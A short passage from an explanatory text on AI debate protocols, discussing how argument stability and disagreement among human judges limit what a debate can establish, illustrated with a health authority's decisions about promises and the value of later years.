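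Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that an unstable argument may fail to establish a true conclusion, but the estimator can still stop it from establishing a false one. They think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. This suspicion is reasonable for the chain of trades, but less reasonable for a patient whose case rests on nine promises, all of which the authority did make. That patient would do better to look for a more robust argument for the same conclusion, if there is one.

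The choice between A and B fails for a different reason. It depends on only one claim, about the value of later years, so it is as stable as an argument can be. But the theorem also assumes that the person at the end of the debate gives the right answer, and judges disagree about this claim even after hearing everything. The 2023 protocol can handle varying answers by having Alice predict how often people would say yes. A debate could then establish that 60% of judges think a later year is worth more than three quarters of an earlier one, but the authority would still have to decide what to do about the other 40%.
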